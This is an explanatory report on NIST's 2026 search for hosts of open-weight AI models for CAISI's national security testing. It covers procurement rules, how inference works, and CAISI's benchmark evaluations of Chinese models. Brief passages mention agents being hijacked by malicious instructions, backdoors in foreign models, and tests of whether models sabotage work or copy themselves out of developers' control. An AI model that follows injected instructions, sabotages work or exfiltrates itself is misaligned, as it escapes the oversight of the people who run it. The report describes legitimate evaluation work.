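# NIST's 2026 search for companies to host open-weight AI models for CAISI's national security evaluations

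## CAISI and the evaluation of open-weight models

On 24 February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked which companies could host and run open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI evaluates advanced AI for national security risks. NIST said in its notice, *AI Model Hosting and Inference*, that the center needed access to hosting services to carry out an assignment from President Trump's AI Action Plan.

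NIST was surveying the market, without promising anyone a contract. As part of the survey, it listed what a government tester needs from a company that runs someone else's model, and two weeks later it added to the list in a revised *AI Model Hosting and Inference*. Understanding these requirements takes some knowledge of what CAISI does and how an open-weight model runs.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

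CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST. NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards, and is not a regulator. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute as an office for defining the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them. The institute also tested models, and NIST announced one pre-release test that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart.

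The institute expected changes after President Trump returned to office, and it was not included in an AI summit in Paris early in 2025. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration had picked a new name that kept "safety", and that an early draft of the press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he objected to "censorship and regulations" that he said were used "under the guise of national security", and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

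The duties Lutnick then listed were less of a break with the past than his rhetoric suggested. CAISI would stay within NIST, help industry write voluntary standards, and act as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also represent US interests abroad against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

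Two further CAISI duties concern foreign AI and bear most directly on the 2026 notice. The first is to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems and track the adoption of foreign systems. The second is to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors activated by a trigger.

CAISI works with American companies by consent. In *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, NIST wrote that leading AI companies voluntarily partner with the center to evaluate their most capable models before deployment. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new testing agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress has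 not written CAISI's responsibilities into law, including its agreements with developers and its testing of foreign models. An administration can therefore change them by announcement, as Lutnick did in June 2025.

The unit has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, Leong (2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the president had ordered AI to be renamed "super intelligence". NIST updated its AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence*, the same day. On 28 October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called the center "recently renamed", so the change most probably came in late September or October. The duties on NIST's page for the renamed center are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of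 "AI". The February notice and the center's evaluations of open-weight models use the name CAISI.

Bennet reported in July that Chris Fall had resigned as CAISI's director after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in (*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). PBS News reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

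### The assignment in the AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement. By NIST's count, it gave CAISI seventeen tasks, from research on AI security to coordinating other agencies. The main national security task is to "evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks in partnership with frontier AI developers" (text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Frontier systems are the most capable of their time. CAISI leads this work with agencies that know about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. According to the plan, America leads in AI, so adversaries will probably soon have the dangerous capabilities found in American frontier models.

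The plan gives CAISI two separate assignments on foreign models. The first, shared with the national security agencies, is to assess the vulnerabilities and foreign influence that could come with "adversaries' AI systems" in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy, and to compare US and adversary systems. The second is to study frontier models from China for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results where appropriate.

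None of these passages mentions open-weight models. In the February notice, NIST wrote that the plan tasks CAISI with evaluating frontier systems "including open weight AI models", but that phrase appears to be NIST's interpretation rather than a quotation from the plan. The plan has a separate section on open-weight models, but its purpose is to encourage them. In that section, the White House argued that startups can use such models without depending on a single supplier, that businesses and governments can use them on data too sensitive to send to an outside vendor, and that academic researchers need access to the weights for rigorous experiments. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called for "a supportive environment for open models".

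NIST's reading is still reasonable, because CAISI could hardly assess China's AI without testing open-weight models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief on the Chinese developers, describes how open-weight releases became the center of China's AI industry. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention with its R1 model. Programmers in many countries use Alibaba's Qwen models, and Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to release the weights of some of its best. American companies and developers are among the users. CAISI's own evaluations also support this reading. It evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, as NIST announced, and later GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June.

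### How a downloaded model answers a question

Suppose that someone downloads an open-weight model and asks it: "Which metal has the lowest melting point?"

A downloaded AI model consists mostly of very large files of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model becomes good at predicting text, and everything the model can do depends on them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these files so that other people can run, study and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them private.

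To run a model, a computer must first load the model's files into the memory of its GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that can do many multiplications at once. A small model fits on a good laptop, but a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That is far more than one GPU can hold, so whoever runs it must spread it across many GPUs that work together.

Software then splits the question into tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words and sometimes parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. The GPUs combine those numbers with the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, perhaps "Mer", adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, which now makes "cury" very likely. This process, called inference, continues one token at a time until the model produces a signal that the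 answer is complete. Many recent models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so even a one-word reply may follow thousands of tokens.

Loading a large model takes time, so hosting means keeping the model loaded to answer requests as they arrive. People usually use a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets a reply. The question about metals travels over the internet to the host's GPUs and the answer, "Mercury", travels back, so the person who asked doesn't need a GPU.

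A benchmark is a standardized test in which an evaluator asks a model many questions and scores the answers. DualChem, which Scale AI developed in a research partnership with CAISI, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reported that Scale had tried it on roughly 30 models, which comes to about 18,000 answers even if each model was asked each question only once. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds correctly. They also answered most of the questions they had identified as ones that might be dangerous.

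Some tests require a model to work as an agent, which means that software connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task in steps. If the model in the example were an agent, its first output might be a command to search a table of melting points. The software would run the search and add the result to the text, and the model would continue from there. A harder task, such as finding a flaw in a large program, can take hundreds of these rounds, each requiring new inference. On the December 2025 page, NIST listed CAISI's tests of whether models can find software vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them, along with attempts by CAISI's staff to break the security of agents.

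### Three routes to an open-weight model

Only the developer of a closed model has the weights, so CAISI has to send its tests to the developer's system. It can do this before the public release if the developer agrees. CAISI depends on the company's cooperation, but the company supplies the GPUs, and the engineers who know the model best run it.

Once an open-weight model's files are public, CAISI can test it without the developer's permission, and a developer in China cannot refuse. But no one has agreed to run the model for CAISI. Unless the developer shares the weights early, CAISI gets them on the same day as everyone else and can begin testing only after the model is in circulation. Someone then has to find the GPUs, load the files and set up the software, and this can be arranged in three ways.

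CAISI can test a model through the developer's own service. Companies that publish weights often sell access to the same model through an API, and an evaluator can open an account like any other customer. The developer supplies the hardware and decides how to configure the model. It also receives the questions, so if CAISI tests a DeepSeek model this way, DeepSeek sees the question about metals.

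CAISI can pay a third-party host, a company that has downloaded a model's published files, loaded them onto its own GPUs and made the model available through an API. These hosts typically offer models from many developers and charge by the token. CAISI sends its prompts to the host, so the developer need not know about them. The host's engineers, who may have had no part in building the model, decide how it runs.

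CAISI can also host the model itself. Its staff download the files, load them onto servers they control, and install and configure the inference software. Test questions sent to the model stay on those servers. The servers may belong to CAISI or be rented from a cloud company. Either way, this counts as self-hosting because CAISI's staff, not another firm's model service, run the model.

In February 2026 NIST was looking for third-party hosts for open-weight models. In the March revision it also asked for direct access to GPUs so that CAISI could load and run a model itself. One supplier might then provide both a ready-made service and the hardware for self-hosting.

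## The notice and its place in federal purchasing

NIST posted its request on SAM.gov, the government's website for contract opportunities, under the number NIST-CAISI-26-SS01. The posting is a sources-sought notice. Agencies publish these notices to find out which companies could do a job before asking any of them for a price. NIST described it as market research under Part 10 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing.

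### Market research under Part 10

The version of Part 10 that applied at NIST in February 2026 was new and very short. The Trump administration is rewriting the whole FAR, and departments have adopted the new text ahead of formal rulemaking. *Procurement Memorandum 2025-09* (Bradley, 2025) directed contracting officers at the Commerce Department to follow the new Part 10 from May 2025. *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (Bradley, 2025) later replaced that instruction with one covering every part of the FAR.

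The FAR Council's new text, *FAR Overhaul*, requires an agency to research the market before it draws up new requirements documents. The same applies before it seeks offers or places an order above the "simplified acquisition threshold", the value up to which agencies can generally use simpler procedures. The agency must record what it learns and may not ask companies for more information than it needs. It can choose how to do the research. The new text lists no techniques, while the older *Part 10* (2026) lists nine, from reading catalogs to holding conferences with possible bidders. NIST chose a public notice, though it could have invited a few hosting companies to a meeting instead.

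The agency must use the research to decide where to buy. Part 10 puts existing governmentwide contracts first, which are contracts that one agency has negotiated and others can order from. If none offers what the agency needs, it must consider whether it could change its requirements to fit one. It turns to commercial services from other sources only after that, and then to commercial services that a supplier would have to modify. NIST might therefore buy model hosting through an existing contract, without a competition open to every company that answered the notice.

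### From a notice to a contract

Once an agency has finished its market research, it can issue a solicitation, a formal request for bids, proposals or quotations. Companies respond to a request for proposals (RFP) with offers, and the government can create a binding contract by accepting one.

NIST expected to issue a request for quotation (RFQ) instead. Companies answer an RFQ with prices and terms, but under the FAR's section *13.004 Legal effect of quotations* (2026), a quotation is not an offer, so the government cannot accept it. For this reason, a Government Accountability Office decision reproduced by Wifcon calls quotations "purely informational." The agency picks a quotation and sends that supplier an order, which is the offer. A contract exists once the supplier accepts by notifying the agency, delivering the service or doing a substantial part of the work. Until then, the agency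 can withdraw the order and the supplier can turn it down.

A sources-sought notice comes before all of this. NIST wrote that the notice was neither an RFP nor an RFQ and did not commit the government to issue a solicitation or award a contract. NIST would not pay for the information companies sent, and it would not answer requests for solicitation documents, because none existed. The notice did not mention a budget or a contract length.

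Companies that answered the notice still took one legal risk, because NIST would assume it had unlimited rights to any technical data they did not mark as proprietary or restricted.

An earlier NIST purchase shows how the later steps can go. On 2 April 2025 the agency announced that it would seek quotations for work on testing AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) warned that the agency still lacked approvals required by an executive order on cost-cutting and might have to cancel the purchase. NIST posted the request for quotations, amended it three times to answer companies' questions, and moved the deadline from 23 April to 9 May. On 14 August, 134 days after the announcement, it awarded agreements to five organizations, including Battelle and Deloitte, with a total ceiling of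 $3 million, according to its award notice.

### The two versions of the notice

NIST listed seven requirements on 24 February. On 10 March, the day answers were due, it published a revision with ten requirements and a new deadline.

| | 24 February | 10 March revision |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Host them within the first few business days after release | Unchanged |
| Accurate inference | Configure models for accuracy, including in reasoning and tool use, and check them against a validation list | Unchanged |
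| Scaling | Expand capacity quickly, without CAISI reserving all of it in advance | Adds high throughput (tokens in and out) and high concurrency (requests at the same time) |
| Choice of models | Offer a large selection, and host others on demand | Unchanged |
| Data retention | Keep no inference data | Unchanged |
| Reliability | Keep the service running with high uptime | Unchanged |
| Cost | Charge typical industry prices | Unchanged |
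| Raw prompting | Not listed | Give unfiltered API access to the model without a chat template, the fixed markup that turns a conversation into a single text |
| Direct GPU access | Not listed | Let CAISI run any workload that needs a GPU |
| Security | Not listed | Meet NIST's standard for controlled unclassified information, and keep equipment, data and processing in the United States |
| Answers due | 10 March, noon | 16 March, noon |
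| RFQ expected | January to March 2026 | Unchanged |
| Award expected | By the end of June 2026 | Unchanged |

The seven original requirements describe a good commercial API service. In the additions, NIST also asked for more control over the model and the hardware, and protection for sensitive government information. NIST underlined the changes but did not explain them, so the notice does not show whether they came from CAISI's staff or from companies that had already replied.

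Neither list was final. Both begin with "include, but are not limited to", so an RFQ could add requirements. It could also relax or drop some, since under Part 10 agencies are to consider changing their requirements if that would let them use an existing contract. Alongside its requirements, the revised security item lists three certifications that NIST would prefer a supplier to have, but a company could respond without them.

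### What companies had to submit

Companies responding to the notice had to email a Word document of at most 12 pages describing their capabilities and similar past work. They also had to give their size, contact details and the identification numbers that the government uses for contractors. NIST did not ask for prices, a demonstration or proof that a company's models ran correctly. A company could describe its validation checklist without showing any results from it.

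NIST also asked respondents to list existing government contracts through which an agency could buy from them. Part 10 directs agencies to look at governmentwide contracts first, so a host with a suitable one could have an advantage over a technically equal host without one.

The revision kept the 12-page limit. A company that had answered the original notice on time had six days to decide whether to send a new statement covering raw prompting, GPU access and security. NIST gave no instructions for companies in this position.

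### How the answers could reserve the contract for small firms

NIST classified the work under industry code 518210, which covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. Under this code, the government counts a company as small if its average annual receipts are no more than $40 million. One stated purpose of the notice was to find out whether small businesses could do the work. Hansen reported in the trade publication MeriTalk that the answers would help NIST decide whether to limit the competition to small businesses, a restriction called a set-aside. NIST left the set-aside field blank in the original posting.

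The decision would depend on a test called the Rule of Two. SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* quotes the rewritten version, under which contracting officers must reserve a contract for small businesses if they reasonably expect competitive offers from at least two responsible ones. If two hosts, each with $30 million in annual receipts, had sent NIST convincing statements, and NIST reasonably expected both to bid at fair market prices, it would have to exclude larger companies from the competition, however good their services were.

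NIST could avoid that result by ordering through an existing contract that several suppliers hold. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Part 19 Overhaul Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), the Rule of Two does not apply to such orders, and the contracting officer may choose whether to reserve them for small businesses. NIST has used this discretion in favor of small firms. In September 2025 it ordered cybersecurity tests for frontier models from Analygence through an existing NIST contract. HigherGov (2025) reports that only small businesses could compete for the order, which drew two bids and was worth up to about $2.1 million.

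Small firms may find model hosting harder to supply than test questions. A small host may rent its GPUs from a bigger cloud company. NIST (2025) warned in an earlier notice about AI testing that the winner of a small-business contract could not pass more than half of the government's payments to firms outside the same category. The hosting notice does not mention this limit. If it applied, a small host that spent most of its revenue on rented GPUs could have trouble meeting it.

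### Similar notices

That earlier notice dates from March 2025, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. The institute wanted help with benchmarks for software engineering and AI research, including tests of whether models could sabotage the work or copy themselves out of a developer's control. Companies had ten days to respond in up to 15 pages, and the notice required more evidence than the hosting notice did. Respondents needed experience in assessing frontier models, as well as technical staff with three to five years in AI. Those that had done similar work also had to supply prices.

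CAISI's next request was for test material. In September 2025, NIST published *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* to find companies that could write and label datasets and translate text among 19 languages. NIST limited responses to six pages but told respondents to identify any requirement they could not meet and to suggest how to make the notice more competitive. It did not ask for such criticism in the hosting notice, although companies could include any other information they thought relevant.

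The Treasury Department published its *Request for Information (RFI) for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Access Services* (2026) eleven days before NIST's notice. Treasury used the same industry code as NIST but wanted to buy tokens directly from companies that develop and operate their own proprietary models, and it was less interested in resellers and other intermediaries. Many of the third-party hosts that NIST needed would fall outside Treasury's definition of a frontier AI company, because they run models that others have built.

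The two agencies also wanted models for different uses. Treasury wanted them for everyday government work such as document analysis and writing code, and asked vendors what tools they had for filtering content and capping use. NIST asked for unfiltered access in its revision. A department has good reason to want filters on an AI system it gives its staff, but filters added by the host can keep a tester from seeing what the model itself would do.

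### The calendar and the search for an RFQ

The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, so the second quarter of fiscal 2026 ran from January to March and the third from April to June. NIST expected to issue the RFQ in the second quarter. The original notice left 21 days between the response deadline and the end of that quarter. The revision moved the deadline to 16 March but kept the same quarter for the RFQ, which left 15 days, 11 of them working days.

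In that time NIST would have had to read the statements, check existing contracts, decide about small businesses and finish the RFQ. The schedule was tight but possible if the staff had already drafted most of the RFQ. Treasury planned a similar schedule, with answers due on 23 February and a solicitation in March.

The award date looks harder to meet if NIST used a full open competition. An RFQ issued on March 31 would have left 91 days until the end of June, but the chemical and biological purchase took 134 days from its first announcement. At that pace, NIST would have made the hosting award in mid-August. However, that purchase involved five suppliers and extra approvals, and an order under an existing contract could have gone faster.

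Web and news searches found no RFQ, award or cancellation for the hosting service. Some bid-tracking sites that reproduce the notice use labels that could mislead. One copy of NIST's revision has the status "Closed", but the date beside it is 16 March, when the response period ended. NationGraph lists the request as *AI Model Hosting and Inference (RFQ)*, with a due date of 10 March, which is the deadline of the original sources-sought notice.

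NIST could also have issued an RFQ without posting it publicly on SAM.gov. In its 2025 notice about datasets, NIST said that a later solicitation might appear there or on eBuy, a purchasing site that the General Services Administration runs for companies that already hold certain government contracts. A small award might also get little publicity. According to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, the interim FAR text required public announcements for awards above $5.5 million, and the two AI testing purchases from 2025 were well below that. CAISI was self-hosting an open-weight model by July 2026, but it could have done so with or without a contract resulting from this notice.

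## How CAISI has run and scored open-weight models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published four full evaluations of open-weight models from China, two before NIST's notice and two after it. These evaluations are the best public record of the work CAISI needed hosting for.

### Four evaluations in ten months

A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, and that the results then stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders were indecisive.

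The first public results came on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

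According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using the developers' APIs. This can only apply to the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, since the other three models are closed.

The second evaluation was of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month on eight capability benchmarks and published the results on 12 December. CAISI (2025) called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5%, up from 36.7% for V3.1. But both models scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Kimi scored 93.1% and GPT-5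 scored 91.8%. CAISI did not describe how it served Kimi, and referred readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods.

The third and fourth evaluations came after the notice. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It ran the model in the cloud on Nvidia H200 and B200 data-center GPUs. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

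CAISI used nearly the same benchmarks for both models. The table gives its scores in percent, with two American models for comparison.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public software | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
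| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 46 | Not reported | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 98 | 94 | 99 |

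For GLM-5.2, CAISI added ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon researchers built from 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable version and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, GPT-5.5 41%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

### From a download to a score

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detail about CAISI's setup. In that evaluation, a task from PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, gives the model a working command-line tool (a program that people control by typing commands) to rewrite in a different programming language.

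CAISI first downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The release had 753 billion weights and took up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). CAISI chose a version that stores each weight in eight bits instead of sixteen, which roughly halves the size, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users.

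CAISI then loaded the weights onto H200, B200 and B300 GPUs in the cloud and applied Z.ai's recommended settings. Some of these limit how much text the model can process at once and how much it can write. Two others, temperature and top-p, control how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. CAISI also kept the model's earlier reasoning in its input as it worked and set its reasoning effort to the maximum. Such details can change scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics benchmarks without Z.ai's prompt for formatting answers.

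For tasks that need tools, CAISI ran the model as an agent with Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's counterpart. In the PortBench example, the agent might read the original program, write part of the new one, try to run it, get an error message, and address the error in the next round.

CAISI limited each PortBench attempt to one million "weighted tokens". Tokens that the model writes count in full, and each new token it reads counts for 23% of a token. Every input token, new or repeated, counts for another 2%, which adds up because the software resends the whole accumulated text to the model in every round.

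Suppose that the model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 tokens of new material, and that the repeated text brings the total input to 20 million tokens. The weighted count is

200,000 + (0.23 × 300,000) + (0.02 × 20,000,000) = 669,000,

which leaves about a third of the budget. The discounts resemble commercial prices. For GPT-5.4 mini, for example, OpenAI charged a sixth as much for new input as for output, and a sixtieth as much for repeated input that it had stored. Giving every model the same budget makes the scores easier to compare, but a model that could have finished the task with two million tokens gets no credit for that.

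Finally, CAISI runs the rewritten program on test cases the model has not seen and records the largest share it passed. GLM-5.2 averaged 42% on PortBench. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that it had set up the model correctly.

### Whose servers CAISI used

NIST had expected to award a hosting contract by 30 June 2026. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. In the assessment, CAISI wrote that it had deployed the Z.ai and DeepSeek models on "CAISI's own cloud-based servers." It did not use either developer's API or third-party services that host their models. It reached the closed American models through cloud APIs.

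CAISI therefore produced these results without the kind of outside hosting that NIST had described in its original notice. Its staff got a model with 753 billion weights running, tested it and finished a 21-page report within 22 days of the model's release.

NIST may still have awarded a contract. CAISI's "own" servers were in the cloud, so it probably rented them, and the company that won the contract could have supplied them. NIST's March revision had asked for this kind of direct access to GPUs. NIST may also have chosen a host whose service was not ready, or CAISI may have planned to use the host for other models. However, CAISI had already served DeepSeek V4 Pro from cloud GPUs in April, two months before the latest expected award date. The simplest explanation is that it already had a supplier of cloud GPUs and kept using it.

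CAISI had a scientific reason to prefer its own servers for these tests. It warned that the same evaluations might give different results if run through the developers' APIs or third-party hosts, especially tests of security and safeguards. Hosting can also limit what evaluators test. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only a selection of cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

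### How CAISI turns many scores into one

CAISI uses item response theory to estimate how far one model is behind another overall, which a table of nine benchmarks doesn't show. Psychologists developed the method for exams. It uses students' answers to the same questions to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

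In the version CAISI uses, each model has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, θ − δ is zero and the model solves the task half the time. The probability approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as ability falls below it. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid of results. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks for its chart of DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier models.

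Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e to the power of θ − δ. A given advantage in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI rescales θ so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds by ten, as in the Elo ratings used to rank chess players.

If a model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time. If the weaker model solves a harder task 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. The stronger model's odds on that task are 10 to 9, so it succeeds about 53% of the time.

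CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 corresponds to about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time.

CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well, but a single ability score can hide how a model's ability varies between kinds of task. Under the formula, a model with a higher score should do better on every task. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than V4 Pro overall, but V4 Pro did better on FrontierScience and all three mathematics benchmarks. Some of those leads are only a point or two and could be chance. The overall score averages a model's strengths and weaknesses, so it depends on how many tests of each kind are included.

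### The dispute over eight months

CAISI expresses the gap in time by finding an earlier American model with about the same ability. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. But the results in DeepSeek's own technical report suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old.

Random error in V4 Pro's score cannot explain that difference, and the disagreement is mainly about which tests to use. If GPT-5 also scored about 800 points, the best American models gained roughly 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro was 28 points, or about two weeks of progress at that rate.

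V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks and trailed it by one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-Bench Verified. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report included none of those three, so they account for most of the extra lag that CAISI found.

Two of the three are held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public. CAISI keeps PortBench to itself, and the ARC Prize Foundation shares the "semi-private" ARC-AGI-2 questions with only a few outside parties. Keeping questions private guards against models recalling answers they could not have worked out, which can happen when questions and answers posted online end up in training data. The results on the two software benchmarks are consistent with this problem. V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 34 behind on PortBench.

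But there are other possible explanations. PortBench may be harder in ways that have nothing to do with leaked answers, and scores on SWE-Bench Verified are so high that they leave less room for a gap. V4 Pro was also far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark, and that complicates the argument. (V4 Pro's 32% on that test is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and filled in the rest with its statistical model.) Because PortBench is private, DeepSeek and independent researchers cannot rerun it. In May, CAISI said it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but a description would not let anyone reproduce the scores.

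Whoever picks the tests can influence the result, and CAISI has a stake in it because its duties include comparing American AI with its rivals. When NIST published the 2025 DeepSeek results, it included a statement from Commerce Secretary Lutnick that "American AI dominates". In response to the suspicion of selective testing, CAISI said it had committed to its full set of benchmarks beforehand and had not chosen any because of the results.

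If so, CAISI could not have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well. That is a real safeguard, and CAISI mentioned no equivalent in DeepSeek's report. However, CAISI did not publish a dated list with its statement, so outsiders cannot check it. Committing to tests in advance also doesn't ensure that the mix is sensible. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, including abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine it reported, so it probably accounted for most or all of that field's fifth of the weight. A company that wants a model to answer science questions would weight the tests differently and find a smaller gap.

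The GLM-5.2 assessment gives some support to CAISI's approach. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. This was the second time in three months that a Chinese developer's claims about its model looked too generous on a test the developer could not have seen.

The assessment also shows that models with similar scores can have different lags in months. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had nearly the same scores on most benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower on PortBench, though within the margin of error. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to a model eight months older and GLM-5.2 to one six months older. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, also ranked GLM-5.2 higher on its independent index, giving it 51 points and V4 Pro 44.

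The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the V4 Pro result as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground. CAISI made a weaker claim, that the American lead tends to be about eight months. The six-month figure for GLM-5.2 does not suggest that the lead was growing.

### What the cost comparison measured

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's costs with those of an American model. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then added up the cost of the tasks that both models solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. In September 2025, by contrast, CAISI had found an American model that matched V3.1's performance for 35% less on average.

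Comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini makes sense for a customer who wants the cheapest model at the level CAISI measured for V4 Pro. A customer who accepts DeepSeek's claim that V4 Pro is as good as Opus 4.6 would compare it with Opus, and the price difference would be much larger. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on cyber tasks that both models always solved, and estimated an average cost of $0.28 for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

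Both institutes used advertised prices. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers but calculated the cost at DeepSeek's price per token, so its comparison reflects roughly what customers would pay DeepSeek, not what CAISI spent on GPUs.

### The British estimate for cyber

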